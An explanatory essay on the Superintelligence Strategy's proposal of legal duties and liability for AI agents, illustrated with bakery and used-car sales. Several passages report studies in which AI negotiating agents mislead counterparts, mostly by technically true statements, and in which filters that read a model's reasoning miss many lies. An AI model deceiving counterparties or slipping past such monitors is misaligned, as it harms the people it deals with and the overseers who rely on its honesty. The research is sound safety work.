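# Legal duties and liability for AI agents as a national competitiveness measure

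## What are AI agents, legal duties and liability, and where does this proposal come from?

Legal duties for AI agents are rules about what software that acts by itself may and may not do. Liability rules determine which person or company is responsible when the software causes harm. Most people who argue for such rules cite public safety, the rule of law or compensation for victims. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead proposes them as part of a national security strategy, among the measures that help a state keep up with its rivals. It proposes that agents should not do what the law forbids, should owe duties to the public and to the people they serve, and should always be traceable to an accountable human or company.

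### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts by itself, such as by sending messages, buying things or running code. A bakery with six employees, for example, might use an agent to order its supplies. Each night the agent reads the stock count, compares it with the week's bookings, checks prices at a few wholesalers, places the orders and pays from the bakery's account, without anyone approving the individual purchases.

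The bakery is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The developer is the company that built the agent. The deployer is whoever puts it to work, for itself or for customers. Here, the deployer is a software firm that sells an ordering service to small food businesses. One party can hold more than one of these roles. If the bakery's owner had set up the agent herself on the developer's platform, the bakery would be both principal and deployer. Development can also be split between companies, since one company often trains the underlying AI model and another builds the agent on top of it.

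*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a real forerunner, a demonstration in which OpenAI's Operator agent looked up the ingredients for a recipe and added them to an online grocery order. The user still had to log in and confirm the payment. That confirmation has some legal weight because it gives the user at least a chance to refuse each purchase, a chance the bakery's owner has given up.

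"AI agent" has no standard definition, which makes statutes harder to draft. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems that direct their own processes and use of tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, includes a system only if it can break a high-level objective such as "make money" into subgoals and do most of its tasks independently, while still relying on its principal for critical decisions. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) set a much higher bar in *Law-Following AI*. They consider systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though they concede that a legal definition should probably require less.

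The bakery's agent would probably meet the Index's test but would certainly fail the expert one, so a duty written for expert-level systems would not apply to it. A definition can also be too broad. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, use tools to reach specific goals, and adapt as conditions change. Read loosely, that might cover the reordering scripts that shops have run for decades.

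### Duty and liability

A legal duty is something the law requires someone to do or not to do. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for a harm or suffer punishment for it. A person usually becomes liable by breaching a duty, but there are exceptions, and much of the argument about AI agents is about them.

Many private claims over an agent's mistakes would fall under tort law, the rules on wrongs for which a victim can sue. In the United States this is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed many of its basic principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: compensating people for injuries, deterring conduct that may cause harm, and punishing those who wrongfully injure others.

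Suppose the bakery's agent finds wheat flour in short supply and substitutes a cheaper blend that contains ground almonds. Nobody updates the cake labels, and a customer with a nut allergy ends up in hospital. She might sue the bakery for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She would have to prove that the bakery owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty (say, by letting software change ingredients without anyone reading the delivery notes), that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused it.

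Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the connection between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen this sort of harm. Foreseeability is harder to establish for agents than for ordinary tools, because agents are meant to work without anyone specifying their steps in advance. Both the developer and the bakery can say they never foresaw the almond flour. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers a related case, in which an agent starts further agents of its own. It argues that if the developer's design keeps the user from seeing what those sub-agents do, the user's failure to step in is a foreseeable result of the design, and so does not break the chain of causation between the developer and the harm.

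Under strict liability, a commercial seller is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. One reason for this rule is that a business can often bear or insure the loss better than an injured consumer can. So the customer could sue the bakery for selling a cake with undeclared nuts in it, without proving anything about how the bakery supervised its software. It is much less settled whether she could also treat the agent as a defective product and sue its developer under strict liability.

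Tort law also makes employers liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called *respondeat superior*. If a human purchasing clerk had carelessly made the same substitution, the bakery would normally have been liable. An AI agent is not an employee, but some legal scholars want to extend the rule to AI agents by analogy. The analogy is attractive because otherwise a business could avoid liability simply by replacing the clerk with an AI agent.

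Negligence law gives less help when a mistake only loses money. Suppose the agent orders 400 sacks of flour instead of 40. Nobody gets hurt, but the bakery loses several thousand dollars. Courts have generally been less willing to consider negligence claims for purely financial losses than for injury or property damage, so the owner would look first to her contract with the software firm. Agents that buy, book and file things will make many mistakes like this.

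### The forbidden act and the guilty mind

Criminal law generally requires a forbidden act (*actus reus*) together with a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024). The degree of blame varies with the state of mind, even when the injury is the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates this with a glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant. A patron who throws the glass at a fan of the opposing team, hoping to hit him, acts purposefully. A patron who drops it on the crowd without particularly wanting to hit anyone, but practically certain that it will, acts knowingly. A patron who leaves it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall, is reckless. A patron who leaves it there without noticing a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed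 is negligent.

For a limited class of crimes, typically involving dangerous things such as explosives or toxic substances, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. Lawyers call these strict liability offences, so "negligence" and "strict liability" each have a criminal meaning as well as the civil one described above.

An agent could take the patron's place. Say the bakery's agent finds a competitor's password for a wholesaler's website and uses it to get the competitor's discount. If a person did this on purpose, it could well be a crime. But the bakery's owner was asleep and didn't intend this, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether software can intend anything. A prosecutor may therefore have a forbidden act but no guilty mind.

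Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by focusing on the act. They acknowledge that much law depends on intention, but argue that developers and lawmakers can still keep AI agents within the spirit of the law by preventing them from carrying out the acts it exists to prevent. This works well for killing someone or breaking into a computer, but less well where an act is criminal only because of the person's state of mind. For example, taking someone else's parcel is theft only if you know it isn't yours, so a rule based on the act alone would have to forbid both theft and honest mistakes, or neither. For such cases, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, which an AI system could have whether or not it has any inner experience.

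### Duties on people, duties on agents, and rights

The phrase "legal duties for AI" can mean quite different things, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Legal duties for AI agents can mean duties on the people who build, deploy or use them. This is mostly how the law works now. For example, in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the case on the responsibility of deployers.

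It can also mean duties on the agent itself, which would be new. The law currently imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore compare telling AIs to follow the law to telling cows or rocks to follow it, since no law applies to them. If an agent had its own duties, it could break the law even when neither its developer nor its principal had.

Giving AI agents legal duties does not entail giving them rights, such as a right to own property. Young children have many legal protections and few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the reverse for AI agents, a status they call "legal actor", which carries duties without rights. They reason that an agent, unlike a tool such as a knife, can read a law and change its conduct accordingly. The law once imposed duties on slaves while denying them rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues mention this precedent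 only to reject it as a model. They also acknowledge that there may be a strong temptation to grant agents rights once agents matter economically and socially.

Critics of legal personhood for AI worry about "responsibility laundering", in which people escape responsibility by blaming their software. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) traces the objection to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, and notes that Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. A legal duty on the agent need not have this effect if developers and principals keep their own duties, as O'Keefe and colleagues intend. But it could if courts came to hold only the agent responsible for its breach. An agent has no money of its own to pay damages and cannot meaningfully be punished with prison.

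In their 2025 proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues phrase their duties as things that agents should do. Yet they refuse to give agents rights or direct accountability, and they want every agent to carry an identifier that links it to a legal entity with humans behind it. The most natural reading is that the agent's conduct has to meet the standard, and a person or company bears the consequences when it doesn't. They don't specify which person or company. For the almond flour, it might be the bakery, the software firm or the developer. Legal scholars and computer scientists were still debating how to divide responsibility in the discussions published in O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

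### The Strategy

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, when the three published their paper in March 2025. The paper is about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They consider it a national security problem because rival states may use it to dominate, terrorists may use it to attack, and its makers may lose control of it. The Strategy has three parts, based on nuclear precedents. Deterrence is meant to stop any state from seeking AI dominance. Nonproliferation keeps advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness concerns a state's own economic and military strength.

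The deterrence part rests on mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state races towards superintelligence, it endangers its rivals either way, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have a strong motive to sabotage the project before it finishes. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that such sabotage is easy enough for states to expect it already, and that this will deter them from racing.

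Agent law is in the competitiveness part, along with military adoption of AI, domestic manufacture of AI chips, easier immigration for AI scientists and measures to keep politics stable through rapid automation. These measures share the claim that a nation's strength will depend on "rapid and prudent adoption" of AI. The document presents deterrence as its principal idea and gives readers the option of skipping the chapters on nonproliferation and competitiveness and going straight to the conclusion.

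The paper also includes a table that matches threats to responses. It lists domestic chip manufacturing as a response to the shift in economic power, but it lists the duties of loyalty that agents would owe their principals as a response to the gradual erosion of human control over AI. This is a little odd, because the paper presents agent law as a competitiveness measure and the loss of human control is a safety concern. Agent law may serve both purposes, but the table does not establish that it does. The case for the proposal depends on whether this kind of law would work, whether it would speed up the adoption of AI, and whether competitiveness is a good reason for having it.

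## What duties would the proposal place on AI agents?

Hendrycks and colleagues see law as a way to rule out the worst conduct without settling what is right in general, so people who disagree about most of ethics can still live under the same rules on fraud and assault. They want a similar approach for AI agents, in which a few duties, aimed at acts rather than intentions, would rule out the worst behaviour and leave the rest to the market.

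The duties are reasonable care towards the public, a ban on stating known falsehoods, and loyalty and candour towards the principal. Suppose, for example, that a man wants to sell a nine-year-old hatchback. His mechanic has told him the gearbox will probably fail within a year. He gives an agent the service records and has it advertise the car, negotiate with buyers by message and agree a price. He also tells it to keep quiet about the gearbox and, if anyone asks, to say it's fine.

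### Reasonable care towards the public

An AI agent would have to take the care that a reasonable person would take to avoid harming others. This is the reasonable person standard from negligence law, which Hendrycks endorsed for AI agents in a *Lawfare* podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025).

The car agent's duty depends on the defect. If the brakes were failing, any reasonable person would see that the buyer or a pedestrian might get hurt, so the agent would have to warn the buyer or refuse to continue the sale. A bad gearbox, like the bakery's surplus flour, mostly costs money, so a duty of care that closely follows negligence law would give this buyer little protection.

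It is also unclear whether an agent should be held to the standard of a reasonable person or a reasonable agent. A reasonable private seller doesn't read every recall notice for his model of car, but an agent could read them all in seconds, and a court might well decide that a reasonable agent would have done so.

### No known falsehoods

The ban on known falsehoods would forbid the agent to tell the buyer that the gearbox is fine. A human seller who said so would already risk a claim for fraud. But the proposed rule is stricter than the one for humans, because the law punishes human lies only in certain settings, such as fraud, perjury and defamation. Read literally, the duty would also forbid an agent to write that the owner can't go below $5,000 when it knows he would accept $4,000. Human hagglers say this sort of thing all the time and usually can't be sued for it.

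The main reason for the stricter rule is trust. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, argues that people have a greater need to trust what AI systems tell them as the systems gain autonomy. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) had already argued at greater length for holding AI to a higher standard in *Truthful AI*. They point out that penalties for human lies often depend on intent to deceive, and that employees avoid lying partly because they may be personally liable. Neither check works straightforwardly on software, which could tell personalised lies to millions of people. They also expect a strict rule to have fewer drawbacks for AI than for humans, since a machine's right to lie matters less and its statements are easier to monitor.

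In a negotiation, though, the rule may also cost the principal money, because his agent can't bluff and the human on the other side can. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) provide some evidence of how much in *Used Car Salesbots?*, in which AI agents haggled over groceries. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. The better-informed agents routinely misled their opponents, yet in all five models tested they got less than half of the gains from trade, so an honesty rule would probably have cost their principals little.

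When researchers trained a small model to maximise its own profit, it struck better deals and became less honest, although they had not rewarded it for deception. Companies that train agents on sales results should expect the same conflict between profit and honesty.

The word "known" also brings back the problem of mental states, which the focus on acts was meant to avoid. Selling a car with a bad gearbox is legal, and whether the sale is fraudulent depends largely on what the seller knows and says. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the proposal mentions guilty intent without explaining how to handle it. Ren and colleagues have a workable answer, at least for lies. They pressure a model to say something false, ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and count a lie when its statement under pressure contradicts its consistent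 neutral answers. In early 2025, none of the leading models whose results they reported was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Those models are out of date, but the method still gives "known" a meaning that a court or regulator could test.

Evans and colleagues see a loophole in any rule based on belief, because a system rewarded for saying false things may come to believe them and so comply with the rule. The car agent could avoid the rule more simply by never opening the service records. Evans and colleagues would instead forbid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. That would cover an agent that calls the gearbox fine without checking. The Strategy's duty of care might cover it too, if courts applied that duty to careless statements.

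Silence is a bigger gap, because if the buyer never asks about the gearbox, the agent can say nothing without stating a falsehood. If he does ask, it can reply that the car got its owner to work every day last winter, which is true but misleading. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that agents tend to deceive in this way. On their honesty scale, 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding information without lying. The better-informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Another AI model did the scoring, and the deception concerned price limits rather than defects, so the figures are only a rough guide to car sales. Still, a ban on outright lies would miss most of the deception they observed.

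A broader rule could follow the definition of deception in *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), which simulates a used-car sale in which the seller privately knows a list of defects and the buyer asks questions. The seller counts as deceptive if it conceals or downplays a known defect, whether by a false statement, an omission or an evasive reassurance. This is much closer to what a buyer wants from an honest seller. It is easy to apply in a simulation, where the researchers wrote the list of defects, but harder in a real sale, where someone must first establish what was wrong with the car and what the agent knew.

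### Loyalty and candour towards the principal

The remaining duty resembles that of a fiduciary, someone entrusted with another person's affairs. The agent should act in its principal's interests and keep him informed. For example, an agent selling a car shouldn't favour a dealer who pays the software firm a commission, and it should tell him about a serious offer even if it expects a better one.

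The owner's order to lie puts this duty in conflict with the others. The most sensible reading is that the duties to the public limit what a principal may order, much as a lawyer must serve her client but may not lie to the court for him. Candour then requires the agent to refuse openly. It should tell the owner that it won't call the gearbox fine, so that he can disclose the fault, lower the price or sell the car himself. It shouldn't pretend to comply while tipping off the buyer.

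Candour can also protect the buyer. New Jersey law, as published in Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023), forbids dealers to misrepresent a used car's mechanical condition and requires them to disclose any material defect they know of. If only the dealer's agent has read the service records, the dealer might say he didn't know about a defect. An agent with a duty of candour would have told him, and he would then have to tell the buyer. Without that duty, a dealer might leave the records to the agent to avoid learning of defects he would have to disclose.

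### Between existing law and over-caution

A table in the Strategy places these duties between two alternatives, agents that would do no more than obey existing law and agents so cautious that they would refuse many harmless requests.

An agent selling a car with a bad gearbox could bluff about the owner's lowest price if it were bound only by existing law, and in some places it could stay silent about the gearbox. An over-cautious agent might refuse to sell a car with any known fault, which would help nobody, since many people will buy a car with a bad gearbox at the right price. Under the Strategy's duties, the agent can sell the car and bargain hard, as long as it doesn't lie.

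Hendrycks acknowledges that this middle position has drawbacks. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, he said that safeguards for chatbots are fairly easy to add, but that agents could involve a real trade-off between safety and rapid adoption, largely because of tort law. He considers the added restrictions reasonable and necessary for long-term economic stability.

### When agents deal with other agents

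The buyer may well have an agent too. Once many agents trade with strangers' agents, they need a reason to trust one another, and duties on individual agents may not provide it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest supporting arrangements, most of them familiar from ordinary commerce.

The most important duty is that every agent would have to carry an identifier. Before discussing a price, a buyer's agent could use it to check that the seller's agent belongs to a real person or company, and refuse to deal if it doesn't. The identifier is also most of what the proposal offers against agents that have escaped human control. Mowshowitz notes that the proposal encourages other AIs not to do business with these agents but doesn't otherwise discuss what should happen.

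Identifying an agent is harder than identifying a car. The law article *How to Count AIs* points out that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances running on more than one model. The seller's agent might use one model to write messages and another to set prices, and start a fresh copy for each buyer. An identifier that leads to the owner or the software firm avoids part of this problem, because a victim can find someone to sue without working out which copy caused the harm. But it doesn't show which component went wrong, which matters if the owner and the firm blame each other.

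Reputation records would let agents see how a counterparty has behaved before. They work better when attached to the person or company behind the agent, since a dishonest agent could otherwise escape its record by taking a new name. Insurance would pay for some of the harm, and insurers would have reason to charge more for careless agents. Hendrycks expects AI companies to try to shift their liability onto insurers, which would raise costs somewhat.

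Other services would check what an agent is about to do and block actions that break the rules, with humans reviewing some decisions. In the car example, a filter could compare the agent's draft message with the service records and stop it from calling the gearbox fine. A filter might also read the agent's reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava tested when a model becomes committed to deceiving by cutting off its reasoning after a given sentence and having it finish from there many times. Sometimes a single sentence made deception much more likely, which would be a good moment to intervene. But depending on the model, such a jump appeared in only 16% to 58% of the deceptive cases, so a filter that relied on these jumps would miss many lies.

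Finally, agents could settle disputes through mediation and put up collateral that they forfeit if they break an agreement. The owner might leave $500 with a third party until the buyer has had the car inspected. This could protect the buyer better than the honesty rule does, because he could collect the money if the gearbox was bad, whether or not anyone had lied about it.

### No rights for AI agents

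The owner would have to pay the deposit, because the agent would have no property. Hendrycks and colleagues would not grant agents rights, which Mowshowitz reads as putting off the question of whether to do so. Either way, the refusal fits their worry that humans will gradually lose control. Agents that could own money and spend it for themselves would need humans less, and it would be harder to take power back from them later.

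One argument for the opposite policy is that an agent that could own property and make enforceable contracts would have something to lose, so it might prefer trade to theft or violence even if its goals were quite unlike ours. This depends on whether the legal system can catch and punish the agent, which is plausible for an agent with roughly human abilities but much less so for the superintelligent systems the Strategy is about.

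### Liability in place of licensing

In a separate proposal in the Strategy's chapter on nonproliferation, Hendrycks and colleagues would presume that developers are partly responsible when someone misuses their systems to cause grave harm, such as when a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon. They propose this instead of licensing, which would try to prevent such misuse by requiring developers to get the government's permission before building or releasing a powerful model.

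Normally, the victims would have to show why a company should pay for a stranger's crime. Under the proposed presumption, a court would start by assuming that the developer is partly responsible, which would give the developer a strong reason to install safeguards beforehand. In the podcast, Hendrycks objected to AI companies disclaiming all responsibility when a customer tells an agent to hack or harass someone, given that they built the technology and run it on their own servers.

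The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has made a more specific proposal. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would face strict liability, on the grounds that reasonable care can't eliminate risks that nobody can anticipate. For somewhat less capable systems, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise. The institute wants this liability to supplement regulation by a federal authority that would also monitor advanced AI. Relying on liability alone is riskier, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

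The presumption against developers wouldn't help the man who bought the hatchback, because a failed gearbox is not grave misuse.

### What the proposal leaves open

Hendrycks and colleagues don't settle who should enforce the duty. If the agent tells the buyer that the gearbox is fine and it fails two months later, the buyer might sue, a consumer protection agency might investigate, or a new body might judge what AI systems say. Evans and colleagues favour specialised institutions, some to certify systems and others to rule on disputed statements, but warn that political interests could capture such bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda.

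The sanction is also unclear, partly because the proposal doesn't say who should bear it, as Mowshowitz complains. It may also matter whether the agent has a legal duty or merely ought to behave as if it had one. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort. To hold an agent's owner liable on the same basis, a court would first have to find that the agent had a duty and broke it.

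Mowshowitz also asks whether agents can sign contracts or make payments, and when those actions bind their principals. If an agent selling a car accepted $4,200 when the owner had hoped for $4,500, the buyer would want to know whether the sale was binding.

Another question is whose law the agent should follow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* presents legal frameworks for agents as a way to keep the United States in the lead, which suggests American law. But used-car law differs even between neighbouring jurisdictions. According to the National Consumer Law Center, every American state has a law on unfair and deceptive practices that covers failures to disclose defects, even when the car is sold "as is". In British Columbia, a private seller has no duty to disclose a known defect but may not actively conceal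 it, according to a summary of court decisions by the legal research company Alexi.

The honesty rule forbids the agent from telling the lie its owner asked for, wherever the buyer lives. The owner also told the agent to keep quiet, and whether it may do so could depend on which side of the border the sale takes place and whether the seller is a dealer. An agent negotiating by message would have to find out both before deciding what not to disclose.

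## How could legal duties make a nation more competitive?

An agent that has to look up disclosure law before it keeps quiet about a gearbox costs more to build and run than one that doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless expect duties like this to strengthen a country. They give only parts of the reasoning, and the most plausible complete version goes like this:

1. A nation's economic and military strength will depend on how widely and how well it adopts AI.
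2. Firms, governments and individuals use fewer AI agents than they could, because they don't trust the agents and don't know who will pay when one causes harm.
3. Legal duties and clear liability make agents more trustworthy and settle who pays, and this is worth more than it costs to comply.
4. So agent law makes a nation stronger.

Hendrycks and colleagues state the claim about adoption directly. They come closest to stating the rest of the argument when they write that insurance for agents would allow "broader participation", presumably because a small business could then use an agent without risking ruin. They also warn that overly restrictive law would harm economic security, so they accept that the law's benefits must outweigh its harms. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that distrust and unclear liability are what hold adoption back.

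Their shorter accounts don't fill the gap. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists legal frameworks among the priorities for competitiveness, but its reason is that clear rules can keep agents within the spirit of the law, which concerns how agents behave and not how many people use them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund ties such frameworks to American leadership but gives no reason. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that red tape and slow government procurement limit the spread of AI, and he expected tort law to add to the delay. The trust argument is the bolder claim that the right law would speed up adoption.

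### Why adoption might matter more than invention

Political research on technology and the balance of power gives the claim about adoption some support. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military invention brings little lasting advantage to a state that lacks the money and organisation to adopt it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies used it far more effectively in the Second World War.

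Jeffrey Ding makes a similar case for whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, which keep improving, have uses in almost every industry and make other inventions more valuable. According to the older theory, a country rises by entering a few leading industries before others do. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book.

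The evidence is mostly historical. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, covers the main cases. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across its industries. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and under the older theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. It didn't, and Ding attributes this to computers spreading faster and further through the American economy.

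One of the reviewers, David Kang, objects that Japan had too few people to catch up and that its governments failed to reform the economy. Ding replies that Japan's income per person peaked at around 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total output at 71%, which shows Japan was a serious challenger. But there are few cases like this, so it's hard to rule out that population or bad policy explains much of why Japan didn't catch up.

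Daniel Drezner raises a more practical difficulty. In Ding's cases, new technologies took decades to affect productivity, so a law passed today might not affect national power until long after the people worried about superintelligence expect it to arrive. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is an exception, since it may replace workers unusually fast and spread by copying itself. If it is, its effects would come sooner, but the steam engine and the machine tool would also be less useful for predicting them.

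Ding (2023) told the Senate's intelligence committee that his claim concerns long-run economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Ding (2023) gave a congressional commission on China the same caveat, and allowed that measures of invention may rightly come first for questions such as national prestige. In *Research*, Ding summarises his work with Allan Dafoe and extends the theory to armed forces. Electricity changed them slowly and partly through the civilian economy, which favoured militaries with a strong industrial base. On this view, a bakery's ordering agent adds very little to military strength, and only after a long delay.

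Superintelligence is hard to reconcile with the theory. The Strategy's deterrence chapter assumes that the first state to build superintelligence might dominate all the others, which would make invention matter more than anything else. The two chapters are consistent only if deterrence works. Hendrycks said in the podcast that states kept from racing to superintelligence would still compete in robotics, AI chips and drones, and adoption could well decide that competition.

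It could also be decisive if no country can keep a lead in AI models. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the most used model on Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025, and that recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese developers compete more on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI than on reaching a grand threshold. Schmidt seems to have moved in the same direction. Drezner writes that Ding's conclusions contradict the earlier worries about China of Schmidt and others, but *The twilight of tech unilateralism* discusses a later op-ed in which Schmidt and Selina Xu urged Americans to stop obsessing over human-level AI.

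Ding supports the claim that adoption matters, but attributes faster adoption to engineering skill. Industrial Britain had mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures, and the United States later had computer science degrees. The evidence so far does not show that adoption needs liability law. A country with too few engineers to connect agents to its firms' systems would gain little from settling who pays for the agents' mistakes.

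### A worked example: 10,000 orders

Doubt about who pays for an agent's mistakes could still stop a business from using one, even if it has all the engineers it needs. Suppose a restaurant chain places 10,000 supply orders a year, and using an agent instead of a clerk would save $2 an order after the subscription fee, or $20,000 a year. About once a year, the agent makes a serious mistake, such as cancelling the food for a wedding, which costs $15,000 on average. That leaves a net gain of $5,000 a year.

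Now suppose it is unclear who would have to pay. The chain assumes it will bear the loss, but it also expects a legal fight with the software firm, has a manager recheck some of the orders, and worries that a court might award the couple more than $15,000. If it counts all this as another $8,000 in costs, the agent looks $3,000 worse than the clerk, and the chain keeps the clerk even though the agent is as good as it was before.

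An insurer might then offer to cover everything for $16,000, which is the average loss plus $1,000 for the insurer's overheads and profit. The premium would free the chain from both the loss and the uncertainty, so the chain would gain $4,000 and buy the agent. A safeguard could increase the gain further. If one costs $3,000 a year and halves the risk, the average loss falls to $7,500, and the chain gains $9,500 even without insurance, once the law has settled who pays.

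| Situation | Yearly costs to set against the $20,000 saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who pays | $15,000 average loss | $5,000 |
| Nobody knows who pays | $15,000 average loss, $8,000 for doubt | −$3,000 |
| Insurance | $16,000 premium | $4,000 |
| Safeguard, and everyone knows who pays | $7,500 average loss, $3,000 safeguard | $9,500 |

Making the developer pay would help businesses more only if it also changed something else. A developer that expected to pay $15,000 a year for each customer like this one would raise its price by about $15,000. The chain's savings on mistakes would go toward the higher price, and it would still gain $5,000. Moving the liability could help if, for instance, the developer were able to build the safeguard once for thousands of customers, because it would now have a reason to do so. A clear rule would remove the doubt equally well whether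 it made the chain or the developer pay.

If the couple can't sue and has to bear the cost of the ruined wedding, the chain gains $20,000 and adopts the agent, though the country still gains only $5,000. If the agent saved $1 an order instead of $2, the chain would gain $10,000 while the country lost $5,000. Making the chain liable would then stop it from using the agent, and the country would be better off. The number of agents in use is therefore a poor measure of national strength, and a law that slows some adoption may still add to that strength.

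A law can also demand too much. Suppose it required a person to approve every order, and each approval took one minute at a wage of $30 an hour. The approvals would cost $5,000 a year, which would cancel the entire net gain if the approvers got bored and caught no mistakes. If each approval took four minutes, the cost would use up the entire $20,000 saving even if the approvers caught every mistake.

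### How the law could change the sums

The law could improve the figures in this example by making agents better, making costs more predictable, making agents easier to insure, or helping buyers tell good agents from bad ones. People tend to group these effects under the word "trust", but they require different laws.

Liability makes agents better if it gives companies a reason to pay for safeguards. In an interview with Noema, *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Schmidt said that Western AI companies worry a great deal about liability and that exposure to lawsuits helps keep them in line. Hendrycks is more sceptical of what companies do voluntarily. In the podcast, he said that competition constrains them so much that most of their behaviour is predetermined, and that over 90% of their effort goes into raising money for more computing power. This is a good argument for a legal duty, because a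 company that pays for the $3,000 safeguard by itself may lose customers to a cheaper rival, but has less to fear if the rival has to buy it too.

Some buyers hold back because today's agents aren't trustworthy, and only better agents would persuade them. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026), many institutions, especially in the US government, are slow to deploy agents because the agents behave unpredictably and attackers can hijack them. Knowing who would pay for a breach wouldn't make one less likely. The institute recommends security standards, guidance on safe deployment and research into reliability. Its report therefore supports the idea that trustworthy agents would spread faster, but it doesn't show that liability is the way to make agents trustworthy.

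Legal duties could also make costs more predictable, and a firm can plan for a cost it knows about even if the agent never improves. The chain can't recover the money it spends connecting an agent to its ordering system, so it has good reason to wait if a court might settle the liability question next year. Developers may wait too. The International Center for Law & Economics cites research showing that ambiguous regulation depresses investment in security, so unclear law might discourage investment in the $3,000 safeguard as well as the agent.

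A clear law can still be expensive for the companies it covers, though. A statute that made the chain pay $25,000 for every ruined wedding would remove the doubt, but it would also remove any interest in the agent. And the Strategy's main duty to the public, reasonable care, is not especially clear, since courts decide what was reasonable after the harm has happened. The International Center for Law & Economics offers some reassurance by pointing to trade secret law, where a similarly loose standard of "reasonable measures" guides companies' security practices without fixing technical details that would soon go out of date. Still, a developer would know much more about its costs after courts had decided a few dozen cases than on the day the duty took effect.

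Insurance deals with the bad luck that remains after the rules are clear. If chains average one serious mistake a year and the mistakes are independent, about 37% of chains will have none in a given year, and about 8% will have three or more and lose at least $45,000. A large company can absorb that loss, but a small one might not survive it. An insurer with a thousand such customers would expect to pay out about $15 million a year, and the actual figure would usually be within a few percent of that. This is probably why Hendrycks and colleagues connect insurance with broader participation.

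The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent, and with AI agents they may not be. If all thousand chains use the same model, one faulty update could cancel a thousand orders in the same week, and the insurer would owe an extra $15 million. It would have to hold more money in reserve and charge higher premiums. At a premium of $20,000, a chain would no longer gain anything from using the agent. Insurers also need to know whose agent caused a loss before they can price the risk. The difficulty of identifying the AI responsible, which is the subject of *How to Count AIs*, therefore affects insurers as well as victims.

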